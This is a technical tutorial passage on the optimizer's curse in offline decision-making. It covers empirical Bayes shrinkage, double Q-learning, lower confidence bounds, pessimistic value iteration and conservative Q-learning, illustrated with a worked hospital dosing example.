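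Shrinkage can also misrank options if it assumes the wrong noise model. In a passage Ben-Haim reproduces in his notes, Smith and Winkler point out that competing plans for an oil field may all depend on one estimate of how much oil is there. If the error in that estimate is the only one and it shifts every plan's estimated value equally, the raw ranking is correct. An analyst who assumed independent errors of different sizes would shrink the estimates by different amounts and could rank the wrong plan first.

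Records can also be filtered before they reach the analyst. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, contrast two cases from online experiments. If a company tests many different product changes and launches those with good results, the posterior mean needs no further adjustment, because the choice depends only on results already in the calculation. If the company tests one change many times and keeps only the successful tests, the posterior mean will be too high unless the analyst also models the filter.

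### Estimating the prior from the data

Ben-Haim's practical objection to the Bayesian remedy is that it is unclear where the prior comes from. *Empirical Bayes* estimates it from the options themselves. Real differences and noise both contribute to the spread of the estimates, so subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the estimates gives an estimate of the prior variance $\tau^2$. The prior mean is the average of the estimates, and the usual formula shrinks each estimate toward it.

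A puzzle in a reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay about Smith and Winkler's paper, illustrates this correction. One box is correctly labelled as holding 50 coins. Nine others are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each of these labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The greedy rule takes the box labelled 60. The nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of this, which leaves $\tau^2 = 5$ and a shrinkage factor of 5/71.5, or 0.07. Shrinking the labels toward their mean reduces the 60 to 49.4, slightly less than the certain 50. The box of 50 was the better choice, since the other nine each held 45 coins.

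Noise can exceed the real differences in practice too. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on a method for improving language model prompts, estimates that the true effects of the changes it tested averaged +1.02%, with a standard deviation of 1.88%. The typical standard error was 3.05%, which gives a shrinkage factor of 0.28. Shrinking an apparent gain of 7% toward the average by this factor would give a corrected estimate of 2.7%.

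The normal prior is convenient but not essential. *SAGE* also describes Tweedie's formula,

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid \hat v] = \hat v + s^2 \frac{d}{d\hat v}\log f(\hat v),$$

where $s$ is the standard error and $f$ is the density of the estimates across all options. Among the highest estimates the density is falling, so its slope is negative and the formula lowers them. With normal distributions it gives the same answer as before. Using it without assuming a shape requires enough options to measure the slope where estimates are rare.

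The best evidence on real forecasts comes from Meta, where Mudd and colleagues compared the first estimates from 167 experiments with the results when the company repeated them on new samples. Shrinking the estimates with one common prior cut the average absolute error by 12%. A version that shrinks extreme estimates less cut it by 21%, because the common prior had pulled the largest effects down too far. In their simulations, the common prior did worse than no shrinkage when very large effects were frequent enough. These comparisons measure forecast accuracy, and more accurate forecasts don't necessarily change which option ranks first.

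Empirical Bayes can lead to worse choices when it shrinks every option toward the same mean, because this assumes that an option's value is unrelated to how noisy its estimate is. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, studied estimates of how well children from low-income families do as adults, depending on the US neighbourhood they grew up in. Neighbourhoods with few such families have noisier estimates and also tend to have better outcomes, so the common mean is too low for them. On a few of the 15 measures, choosing neighbourhoods by shrunken estimates gave worse results than choosing by raw ones. Letting the prior depend on the standard error fixed this. The median gain over standard shrinkage was 3.2 times the gain of standard shrinkage over the raw estimates.

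In offline data, rarely used actions may well be worse than the others. Competent doctors seldom give a treatment they expect to fail, so a treatment with few records is probably worse than average, and a prior mean shared by all treatments is too high for it. A prior with a lower mean for rarely used actions would lower their estimates, much as a penalty does. That prior would depend on a belief about how the doctors chose, and it would be wrong for data from doctors who chose at random.

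The example with a thousand actions shows another limit. About ten of the 999 rarely tried actions succeeded on their single try, which puts their average success rate near 1% and corrects the mean of the uniform prior. But one try per action provides no information about how much the success rate varies between actions. If all 999 actions have a 1% success rate, an action that succeeded on its only try still has a 1% chance of succeeding again. If 1% of the actions always succeed and the rest never do, that action will always succeed, and the greedy rule is right to pick it. The data follow the same distribution in both cases, so only repeated tries of the same action could distinguish them.

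### Actions with no records

When an action has no observations, the shrinkage factor is zero and the posterior mean is the prior mean. Aouali and colleagues likewise note that when a prior treats actions as independent, data on other actions don't affect the posterior of an unseen action, which remains exactly its prior.

On the ward, all 60 patients who got worse received the low dose, and 30 of them survived. A uniform prior gives the low dose a posterior mean of 31/62, or 50%, and the high dose, with no data in that state, keeps its prior mean of 50%. Raising that prior mean to 51% would make the high dose the preferred choice, although its true survival rate is 30%. This overestimate is smaller than the network's 0.95, but more records of the old treatment would not correct it either.

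Data on one action can improve the estimate for a similar action if the prior links their values. Aouali and colleagues use priors in which the values of many actions depend on a few shared factors, such as the ingredients of a drug and their dosages. Suppose true values have a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the values of a drug's low and high doses have a correlation of 0.9. If the low dose averages −1 over 99 patients, with unit noise, its posterior mean is −0.99. The posterior mean of the untried high dose is then 0.9 × −0.99 ≈ −0.89. A doctor who treated the doses as unrelated would estimate the high dose's value as zero and prefer it to a standard treatment known to be worth −0.5. Using the correlation reverses that choice. But the result depends on the assumed correlation, which can't be checked against the records because they contain no patients on the high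 dose.

### Choosing with some of the data and evaluating with the rest

Splitting the data corrects the forecast without a prior, but it leaves fewer records for choosing the action. In the bandit whose two arms are worth 0.5 and 0, with 50 records each, choosing from all the records picks the worse arm 0.6% of the time, and choosing from half of them picks it 3.9% of the time. *Cross-fitting* uses each part of the data in turn for choosing and for evaluating, then averages the results. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several such corrections in simulated experiments. Cross-fitting gave the least biased forecast for the winning treatment when the treatments were equal or fairly similar. The uncorrected averages gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed at all, because regret depends only on which treatment wins and they use all the data for that decision.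 Raw averages work well for this when each treatment has a similar number of people, but with very uneven counts they can fail, as they do with the thousand actions.

The maximum in the Q-learning update causes selection bias too, because it uses the same estimates to choose the next action and to value it. Double Q-learning, which *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* credits to van Hasselt, keeps two sets of Q-values learned from different data. One set chooses the next action and the other supplies its value:

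$$Q^A(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q^B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q^A(s',a')\big).$$

At each step the algorithm picks at random which set to update. In van Hasselt's experiments it converged faster than ordinary Q-learning.

If $Q^A$ and $Q^B$ have independent errors and $Q^B$ is unbiased, then $Q^B$'s value for the action that $Q^A$ chose is right on average. That action is sometimes not the best one, so the update tends to slightly underestimate the best action's value. In the two-arm bandit with 25 records per arm in each half, the update would average 0.48 instead of 0.50.

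Neither method makes up for poor coverage. If we split the thousand-action data evenly, the half used for choosing contains about 500 bad actions with one record each, and the greedy rule picks a lucky one about 99% of the time. The other half has no record of that action, so we can't use it to evaluate the choice. On the ward, both of double Q-learning's networks would have to extrapolate to the high dose for patients who are worse. If the networks have the same design and train on records from the same doctors, they may well make the same mistake. When both return 0.95, double Q-learning chooses the high dose and passes the inflated value back to day 1, just as ordinary Q-learning does.

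## Subtracting a confidence margin: lower bounds and pessimistic value iteration

Double Q-learning chose the high dose for the ward's sicker patients because it compared an invented 0.95 with a survival rate from 60 patients as though both were equally reliable. A lower confidence bound (LCB) subtracts a margin from every estimate, and the margin is wider where data are scarcer. Unlike shrinkage, this needs no prior for the true values, only a limit on how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth.

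### The rule for a single choice

Write $w_x$ for the margin of option $x$. The LCB rule has three steps.

1. For each option $x$, compute the average $\hat v_x$ of its $n_x$ recorded rewards.
2. Set the margins so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate is within its margin of the true value: $|\hat v_x - v_x| \le w_x$ for all options at once.
3. Choose the option with the highest $\hat v_x - w_x$.

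If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality provides suitable margins. The chance that an average of $n$ independent rewards misses its true value by more than $w$ is at most $2e^{-2nw^2}$. For treatments A (four survivors out of four) and B (70 out of 100), margins of 74 and 15 percentage points hold simultaneously with at least 95% probability. The lower bounds are 26% for A and 55% for B, so the rule picks B. The earlier bounds of 47% and 62% were tighter because they used the exact binomial distribution, and each covered only one treatment's error in one direction.

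With $c$ for the chosen option and $b$ for the best one, the regret bound takes one line. Whenever all the margins hold,

$$v_c \;\ge\; \hat v_c - w_c \;\ge\; \hat v_b - w_b \;\ge\; v_b - 2w_b .$$

The left inequality holds because $c$ is worth at least its lower bound, and the middle one because $c$ has the highest lower bound. The right one holds because the estimate for $b$ is too low by at most $w_b$. So the regret $v_b - v_c$ is at most $2w_b$, twice the margin at the best option.

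This bound does not depend on the margin of the chosen option. A bad option with few records has a wide margin, so its lower bound is low and the rule passes over it. If its lower bound is still the highest, its true value is at least that high, and choosing it causes little regret. For the greedy rule, the same margins guarantee only that regret is at most $w_b + w_c$, and the chosen option $c$ may have the widest margin of all.

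In the bandit with a thousand actions, the good action has 10,000 records and a margin of 0.023, so the LCB rule's regret is at most 0.046 with 95% probability. An action with one record has a margin above 1, which makes the greedy rule's bound useless for that action. The greedy rule's actual regret was 0.98.

The best option may itself have few records. The chain of inequalities works just as well with any other option $x$ in place of $b$, which gives

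$$v_b - v_c \;\le\; \min_x\big[(v_b - v_x) + 2w_x\big].$$

If the best treatment has a margin of 40 points and another treatment, 3 points worse, has a margin of 5 points, the regret is at most 13 points.

### Why more options need wider margins

A margin that holds for one option 95% of the time will not hold for 20 options at once 95% of the time. The usual remedy is the *union bound*: the chance that at least one margin fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances of failing. With $k$ options, we allow each margin a failure probability of $\delta/k$, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives

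$$w_x = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n_x}} .$$

So bad options affect the guarantee only through their number, and the effect is small. For an option with 100 records and $\delta = 5\%$, the margin is 14 points if it is the only option, 18 points among 20 options, 23 among a thousand and 30 among a million. The union bound is conservative because it adds up the failure probabilities even when several margins tend to fail together.

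The margin becomes too wide to be useful when the options are whole policies. A problem with 100 states and ten doses has $10^{100}$ policies. Even if the data were as informative about each policy as 100 complete records, the margin would be 108 points, wider than the whole range of survival rates. But the same problem has only 1,000 pairs of state and dose, and a pair with 100 records has a margin of 23 points. Methods for tasks with several steps therefore usually set margins for pairs. The drawback is that these margins add up along a policy's path.

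### Pessimistic value iteration, line by line

Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, applies this idea to a task with $H$ steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It works backward from the last step, because an action's value depends on the states it leads to. At each step it estimates the *backup*, which is the immediate reward plus the learned value of the next state, averaged over everything that may happen:

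$$B_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_h + \hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h = s,\, a_h = a\big].$$

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Set $\hat V_{H+1} = 0$, since no reward follows the last step. Start with $h = H$.
2. Estimate the backup from the data. If there are few states, the estimate $\hat B_h(s,a)$ can simply be the average of $r + \hat V_{h+1}(s')$ over the records of action $a$ in state $s$.
3. Subtract a penalty: $\bar Q_h(s,a) = \hat B_h(s,a) - \Gamma_h(s,a)$.
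4. Truncate the result. Raise negative values to zero, and lower any value above $H-h+1$, the most reward that the remaining steps can bring. This gives $\hat Q_h$.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$.
6. Store that action's $\hat Q_h$ as the state's value $\hat V_h$, move back one step and return to line 2.

Line 3 makes PEVI pessimistic by subtracting $\Gamma_h$. Many online algorithms add the same quantity as a bonus, which makes the learner try actions it knows little about. PEVI subtracts it because an offline learner can't try those actions.

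For the guarantee to hold, the penalty must be large enough. Jin and colleagues call $\Gamma$ a $\xi$-*uncertainty quantifier* if, with probability at least $1-\xi$,

$$|\hat B_h(s,a) - B_h(s,a)| \le \Gamma_h(s,a)$$

for every state, action and step at once. The backup $B_h$ uses the learned value of the next state, not the true one. The penalty therefore has to cover only the error made at this step, and errors from later steps have penalties of their own.

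The margin also requires that rewards and next states in the data depend only on the recorded state and action. The doctors may have chosen doses in any way, even changing their approach as results came in, provided this condition holds. It fails if they gave the high dose to patients who looked worse in ways the records omit, and no margin based on the number of records will cover the resulting bias.

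### Twice the penalty along the best policy's path

Under these conditions, with probability at least $1-\xi$,

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1) + \dots + \Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\big].$$

The bandit inequality is the case $H = 1$. The proof shows that the local error $\iota_h = B_h - \hat Q_h$ always lies between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$ and then uses the three-part decomposition of the loss.

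We assume that every penalty is at least as large as the corresponding error, so $\bar Q_h = \hat B_h - \Gamma_h \le B_h$. If $\bar Q_h$ is negative, truncation makes $\hat Q_h$ zero, and $\iota_h = B_h \ge 0$ because rewards are never negative. Otherwise $\hat Q_h \le \bar Q_h \le B_h$, so $\iota_h \ge 0$.

For the upper limit, note that $\bar Q_h \le B_h \le H-h+1$, so the cap in line 4 never lowers anything and $\hat Q_h \ge \bar Q_h$. Hence

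$$\iota_h \;\le\; B_h - \bar Q_h \;=\; (B_h - \hat B_h) + \Gamma_h \;\le\; 2\Gamma_h .$$

The local errors are now nonnegative and enter the spurious correlation with a minus sign, so that term is zero or negative. The optimisation error is also zero or negative, because line 5 is greedy. Only the intrinsic uncertainty can be positive, and it is at most twice the expected sum of the penalties along the best policy's path.

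### The ward again, with penalties

For the ward's six state-dose pairs, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a penalty of $1.66/\sqrt n$ at 95% confidence. We cap it at 1 because a patient's total reward never exceeds 1. On day 1, the penalty is valid whatever values are learned for day 2, because there are only two possible next states and an error in the estimated share of stable patients changes the backup by at most the size of that error. The network still returns 0.95 for the missing row.

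| Day and state | Dose | Patients | Estimated backup | Penalty | Pessimistic Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2, stable | low | 70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Day 2, stable | high | 70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Day 2, worse | low | 60 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Day 2, worse | high | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Day 1, admitted | low | 100 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Day 1, admitted | high | 100 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

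On day 2, PEVI chooses the low dose in both states, giving them values of 0.70 and 0.29. The day 1 backup is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.29 = 0.62 for the low dose and 0.54 for the high dose. Subtracting the penalties reduces these to 0.45 and 0.37, so PEVI gives low doses throughout. It saves 82% of patients, compared with 66% for the greedy rule.

If the recorded rates are the true ones, each local error on this path equals its penalty. Their expected sum along the path is 0.17 + 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.21, or 0.37. The spurious correlation is −0.37, the intrinsic uncertainty is +0.37 and the optimisation error is zero, so the regret is zero. The theorem's bound is larger, at 0.73, because it drops the negative spurious correlation and allows for backup estimates that are too low by a full penalty.

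PEVI also underestimates the value of its own policy, forecasting 45% when the true value is 82%. When the penalties hold, no local error is negative, so the learned policy is worth at least its forecast. A hospital can therefore use the 45% as a lower bound, though it is a poor estimate of the policy's actual value.

With 100 times as many patients, the penalties for the recorded rows shrink tenfold and the bound falls to 0.07. The missing row, the high dose for patients who are worse, keeps its penalty of 1, but this does no harm as long as the best policy never gives those patients the high dose.

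Now suppose that the high dose really saves 95% of these patients. The best policy then starts everyone on the high dose and saves 92%. PEVI's records and choices are unchanged, so its regret is 10 points. The theorem's bound is 1.37, which rules out no possible regret. With unlimited data it would still be 0.80, because 40% of the best policy's patients receive a dose with a penalty of 1. Once PEVI has dealt with the selection error, uncertainty about the best policy remains, and records of other treatments don't reduce it.

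A more useful bound compares PEVI with a policy that the data cover. The proof works for any policy $\pi$, not only the best one, so PEVI does nearly as well as every policy with small penalties along its path. In this case, giving only low doses is such a policy, and with unlimited data the bound on the regret falls to 10 points, the gap between that policy and the best one. PEVI can also improve on the behaviour policy. The doctors gave each dose to half of the patients on day 1, but the records of their worse choices do not count against the learned policy.

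### Actions that share features

Penalties based on counts are useless if hardly any state occurs twice. Jin and colleagues therefore also study *linear* problems, in which $d$ numbers, the features $\phi(s,a)$, describe each pair of state and action. The expected reward and the probability of each next state are both linear in these features. The backup is then linear too, whatever values the next states have, and a regression on the features can estimate it. For $K$ recorded trajectories, the penalty is

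$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda_h = I + \sum_{\tau=1}^{K}\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)\,\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)^\top .$$

The matrix $\Lambda_h$ measures how much data there is in each direction of feature space. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty is $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of records of that pair. Otherwise, records of similar actions also reduce the penalty.

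For example, a single decision about a drug could have features $(1, x)/\sqrt2$, where $x$ is the dose as a share of the maximum. If 50 patients received no drug and 50 received half the maximum, the square root in the penalty is 0.13 for each of these doses and 0.28 for the untried full dose. With 100 times as many patients, the 0.28 falls to 0.03. More records of the tried doses reduce the penalty for the untried one because we assumed that the dose has a linear effect, whereas more records of the usual treatment did not help with the ward's missing row. If survival actually improves up to half the maximum and then gets worse, the penalty for the full dose still shrinks with more data, but the estimate for that dose stays wrong.

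In a Bayesian regression with unit noise and a standard normal prior for the weights, the square root is the posterior standard deviation of the prediction, and PEVI's estimated backup is the posterior mean. PEVI therefore subtracts $\beta$ posterior standard deviations from an already shrunken estimate, whereas a Bayesian who cares about average results would subtract nothing.

The theorem sets $\beta = c\,dH\sqrt{\ln(2dHK/\xi)}$, so the penalty grows in proportion to the number of features and to the number of steps, apart from the logarithm. The constant $c$ has no stated value, so the theorem determines how the penalty should grow but not how large it should be. If the data cover the best policy well, the regret is at most of order

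$$d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt{\ln(4dHK/\xi)}\,/\sqrt K .$$

Ignoring the logarithm, doubling the number of features requires 8 times as many trajectories for the same bound, and doubling the number of steps requires 16 times as many.

Part of the dependence on $d$ comes from using the same data at every step, because the margin then has to hold for every value function the algorithm might have produced. Splitting the data between the steps reduces $\beta$ from order $dH$ to order $\sqrt d\,H$. But each step then has only $1/H$ of the trajectories, so splitting helps only when there are fewer steps than features.

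### How much better any method could do

Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a dataset on which the expected ratio of the regret to

$$\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sqrt{\phi(s_h,a_h)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s_h,a_h)}\Big]$$

is at least some fixed constant. PEVI's upper bound is $2\beta$ times the same sum. The two match except for constants and the factor $\beta$, and in this sense PEVI is nearly optimal. With ten features and 20 steps, though, $dH$ alone is 200.

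The proof uses a problem in which only the first action matters. That action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to one that gives no reward. The problem has two versions, which differ in whether action 1 or action 2 is more likely to reach the rewarding state. If the two actions have similar chances of reaching it, both versions produce similar data, and no algorithm can do well in both.

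For instance, suppose the success chances are 55% and 50%, with 100 records of each action and ten rewarded steps afterwards. A learner who picks the action with the higher recorded success rate will choose the wrong one about 24% of the time, losing half a point of expected reward. No other rule has a lower error rate averaged over the two versions.

In this example, both actions have the same number of records, so the greedy rule and the LCB rule make the same choice. The lower bound shows that no method can do much better than PEVI in the worst case, but it does not establish whether other methods can do as well.

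### From no penalty to the full penalty

A theorem that covers the worst case may call for a larger penalty than a typical problem needs. Buckman and colleagues study a family of methods that multiply the penalty by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They work with discounted rewards, but the construction is the same: at each step, the method subtracts $\alpha$ times a margin for the error in the backup. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the discounted sum of the full margins that policy $\pi$ would meet in the environment as estimated from the data. The unpenalised estimate of $\pi$'s value is then within $\mu_\pi$ of the truth, and the penalised estimate is $\alpha\mu_\pi$ lower. It can therefore be too high by at most $(1-\alpha)\mu_\pi$ and too low by at most $(1+\alpha)\mu_\pi$. Putting these limits into their general regret bound gives

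$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \min_\pi\big[(V^{\pi^*} - V^\pi) + (1+\alpha)\mu_\pi\big] + (1-\alpha)\max_\pi \mu_\pi .$$

At $\alpha = 0$, the method is greedy, and the bound is small only if the data determine the value of every policy. At $\alpha = 1$, the maximum disappears from the bound, which is then small if one good policy has a small margin. If the margin is 5 points for the best policy and 60 for the least-known one, the bound is 65 points at $\alpha = 0$, 37.5 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 10 at $\alpha = 1$.

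Buckman and colleagues write that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between the extremes. Their bound doesn't support this. The maximum is at least as large as any single $\mu_\pi$, so raising $\alpha$ never increases the bound, which is always lowest at $\alpha = 1$. The claim is still plausible for actual regret, because margins wide enough for the worst case are wider than most real errors.

They tested the predictions on their grid of 64 squares, with four possible moves and a one-in-five chance that a move goes in a random direction. They compared four methods: imitating the behaviour policy, the greedy method, the penalty based on uncertainty, and a "proximal" penalty that grows as the learned policy departs from the behaviour policy, regardless of the amount of data. One experiment fixed the dataset at 2,000 moves and varied the behaviour policy from random to optimal. Another used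 a behaviour policy that was half random and increased the data from one move to 200,000. Each result was an average over 1,000 trials.

The results broadly matched the theory's predictions. Imitation did as well as the policy it copied. The greedy method and the uncertainty penalty both approached the best policy as the data grew, but the uncertainty penalty also did well with limited data from a good behaviour policy. The proximal method improved somewhat on imitation but then stopped improving, because its penalty does not shrink with more data.

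The penalty in these experiments was far smaller than the theorem's. With 256 pairs of square and move and a discount factor of 0.99, the margin in their appendix is about $215/\sqrt n$ at 95% confidence. For the experiments they absorbed all constants into $\alpha$ and set it to 1, which leaves roughly $1/\sqrt n$. For a pair with eight records, about the average in a dataset of 2,000 moves, the theorem's penalty is 76 and the experimental one is 0.35, where a policy's value is at most 100. In the theorem's terms, $\alpha$ was about 0.005, which makes the bound almost the same as the greedy method's. The experiments therefore support penalising scarce data more heavily, but not penalties as large as the guarantee requires. Buckman and colleagues also found $\alpha$ by a manual search, though they point out that tuning it means trying policies in the environment, which an offline learner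 can't do.

### Guarantees for more flexible models

With neural networks, a valid margin is hard to find at all. Learning from one state changes the network's values for others, so a count of records no longer measures how wrong an estimate may be. Buckman and colleagues knew of no sound method in 2020, and they tested only the proximal penalty in four simplified Atari games. The penalty usually combined the strengths of imitation and the greedy method. In Freeway, however, it barely improved on imitation, even where the behaviour policy was random enough for the greedy method to play almost perfectly.

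Theory for large state spaces usually replaces counts with assumptions about the class of functions that the learner can fit. Jiang and Xie stress that *realizability*, the condition that this class contains the true Q-function, is often insufficient in reinforcement learning. Many results instead assume *Bellman completeness*, meaning that the backup of any function in the class is also in the class. Linear problems have this property by construction. For other classes, adding functions can break completeness, because the new functions' backups must also be in the class.

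Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys results that promise a nearly optimal policy with high probability. Most of them fit a pattern that Steier offers as a reading aid, not a theorem. The number of samples needed is roughly the product of a coverage factor, a measure of the model's complexity, a power of the number of steps, and $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable regret. Halving the acceptable regret therefore takes about four times the data. An offline learner can't improve the coverage factor, and if it is infinite, no amount of data guarantees an improvement without further assumptions.

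Steier regards the worst-case number of samples needed as settled for problems with few enough states to list. The open questions concern models that can't represent the truth exactly. Their error comes from the model's limits, noise and poor coverage, and theorists lack sharp results on how these three trade off. Bellman completeness can also rarely be checked in practice. Applying the linear penalty to features from an arbitrary deep network may therefore produce narrow margins around wrong values, and Steier warns that such bounds can give misleading confidence.

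## Handling actions the data do not support: worst cases and conservative Q-learning

Pessimistic value iteration subtracted a penalty of 1 for the ward's missing row, the high dose for patients who are worse. That penalty was based only on survival rates lying between 0 and 1, not on the records. At $n = 0$, Hoeffding's limit of $2e^{-2nw^2}$ on the chance of an error larger than $w$ is 2 for every $w$, which does not constrain a probability. An action with no records has no average, so there is no sampling error to bound.

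The value of an unsupported action must therefore come from an assumption. For the ward's high dose, a uniform prior gave 50%, and the worst case consistent with the data gives 0%. A smoothness assumption uses similar cases. If the values of the two doses never differ by more than 20 percentage points in the same state, the low dose's 50% puts the high dose between 30% and 70%.

Even when we state no assumption about the value of unrecorded actions, Q-learning makes one implicitly. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a table of states and actions converges to the optimal values for an altered problem, in which every unrecorded action ends the process and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. If we fill the ward's table with ones at the start, the high dose keeps its value of 1 and the learner chooses it. If we start with zeros, the learner does not choose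 it. A neural network's extrapolated value of 0.95 plays the same role as these initial values, but is harder to notice.

### Forbidding an action assumes the worst about it

The simplest remedy is to forbid unsupported actions. When the Q-learning update looks for the best next action, it searches only those in the dataset $\mathcal D$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a':\,(s',a')\in\mathcal D} Q(s',a').$$

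This rule contains no value for the missing action, so it seems to avoid any assumption. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, prove that it is equivalent to a worst-case rule. Their proof uses a *robust decision process*, which has a set $\mathfrak M$ of possible worlds instead of a single one. We rate each policy $\pi$ by its value $J(\pi,m)$ in the world $m$ that is worst for it, and choose the policy with the best rating:

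$$\max_\pi \min_{m\in\mathfrak M} J(\pi,m).$$

In every world in the set, recorded state-action pairs produce rewards and next states with the same frequencies as in the data. An unrecorded pair leads to a dead end that the process never leaves. The rewards for that pair and in the dead end can have any distribution on $[-r_{\max}, r_{\max}]$. The equivalence then follows in three steps.

1. In the worst world, an unrecorded action earns $-r_{\max}$ at once and at every later step, for a total of $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.
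2. No policy can earn less than this, so every recorded action is worth at least as much.
3. The maximum over all actions therefore equals the maximum over recorded actions, which gives the restricted update.

The argument needs at least one recorded action in every next state, because otherwise the restricted maximum has nothing to choose from.

On the ward, the rule picks the low dose for patients who are worse. It makes the same choice if we code death as −1 and survival as 0, because it never assigns a value to the missing outcome. Inverse propensity weighting lacked this property because it counted missing rewards as zero regardless of the scale.

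Forbidding unsupported actions addresses missing data but not selection bias among recorded actions. The worlds in $\mathfrak M$ differ only on unrecorded pairs, so the rule treats an estimate as exact even when it comes from a single record. If one patient in the worse state had received the high dose and survived, the high dose would have support and a recorded survival rate of 100%, so the rule would prefer it to the low dose. In the bandit with a thousand actions, every action has at least one record, so the rule forbids nothing and fails as often as the greedy rule.

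### Two methods that keep to recorded actions

When measurements and doses are continuous, hardly any exact pair occurs twice, so practical methods need a looser definition of "recorded". Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), developed by Fujimoto and colleagues, uses a generative model trained on the data to propose actions like those recorded in similar states. A second network adjusts each proposal slightly, and BCQ then selects the adjusted action with the highest estimated value from a Q-network. BCQ trains two Q-networks and gives more weight to the lower of their estimates in the update, which penalises unfamiliar states.

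Batch-constrained Q-learning provably does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state, provided the problem has no randomness and few enough states to list. The lack of randomness matters because a single record of an action in a state then shows its exact outcome.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) updates values using only the state-action pairs in the data, without generating other actions during training. It approximates the maximum by a regression that gives more weight to recorded actions with higher values. Ni and colleagues include BCQ and IQL among the methods whose idealised update is the restricted maximum, so their worst-case interpretation covers both.

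### The training objective of conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the Q-values of some actions during training and raises those of others, without forbidding any. It does not need a separate model of the behaviour policy. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most earlier methods did need one, which is hard to fit when the data come from several sources.

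Write $\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ for the share of the records in state $s$ that contain action $a$, and $\mu(a\mid s)$ for a distribution over the actions whose values we want to lower. Let $\hat B^\pi \hat Q^k$ be the backup estimated from the data, with the next state valued under policy $\pi$. Each round of training then solves

$$\hat Q^{k+1} = \arg\min_Q\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\hat B^\pi\hat Q^k(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

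Minimising the average under $\mu$ lowers the values of the actions that $\mu$ favours. The average under $\hat\pi_\beta$ has a minus sign, so minimising the whole expression raises the values of recorded actions. The squared error keeps the values close to the estimated backups. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the first two terms count against the third. (It isn't the multiplier between 0 and 1 in Buckman and colleagues' bound.)

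To evaluate a fixed policy, we set $\mu = \pi$. To learn a policy, Kumar and colleagues let $\mu$ favour the actions with the highest current Q-values, and add an entropy bonus that keeps it from concentrating on one action. The solution is $\mu(a\mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}$, and substituting it into the objective turns the first two terms into

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb E_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big].$$

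The logarithm is a *soft maximum*, a smooth function that is close to the highest Q-value when one action stands out. In the ward's worse state, the network's Q-values are 0.95 for the high dose and 0.50 for the low dose, so $\mu$ gives the high dose 61% of the weight. All the recorded patients got the low dose. The two terms therefore push the high dose's Q-value down with strength $0.61\alpha$ and the low dose's Q-value up with the same strength.

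The soft maximum makes CQL sensitive to the units of reward. If survival counts as 100 points instead of 1, the two values become 95 and 50, and $\mu$ puts almost all its weight on the high dose. Multiplying $\alpha$ by 100 as well doesn't undo the change.

### The penalty depends on proportions

For a single decision we can solve the objective exactly. Let $\bar r(a)$ be the average recorded reward of action $a$. Setting the derivative with respect to $Q(a)$ to zero gives

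$$\alpha\big(\mu(a) - \hat\pi_\beta(a)\big) + \hat\pi_\beta(a)\big(Q(a) - \bar r(a)\big) = 0,$$

and dividing by $\hat\pi_\beta(a)$ gives

$$Q(a) = \bar r(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a)} - 1\right).$$

The penalty on action $a$ is $\alpha(\rho(a) - 1)$, where $\rho(a)$ is the action's probability under the penalised distribution $\mu$ divided by its probability in the data. The penalty is negative for any action that is more common in the data than under $\mu$, so CQL raises that action's value above its recorded average. In problems with several steps, the same formula holds in each round, with the estimated backup in place of $\bar r(a)$.

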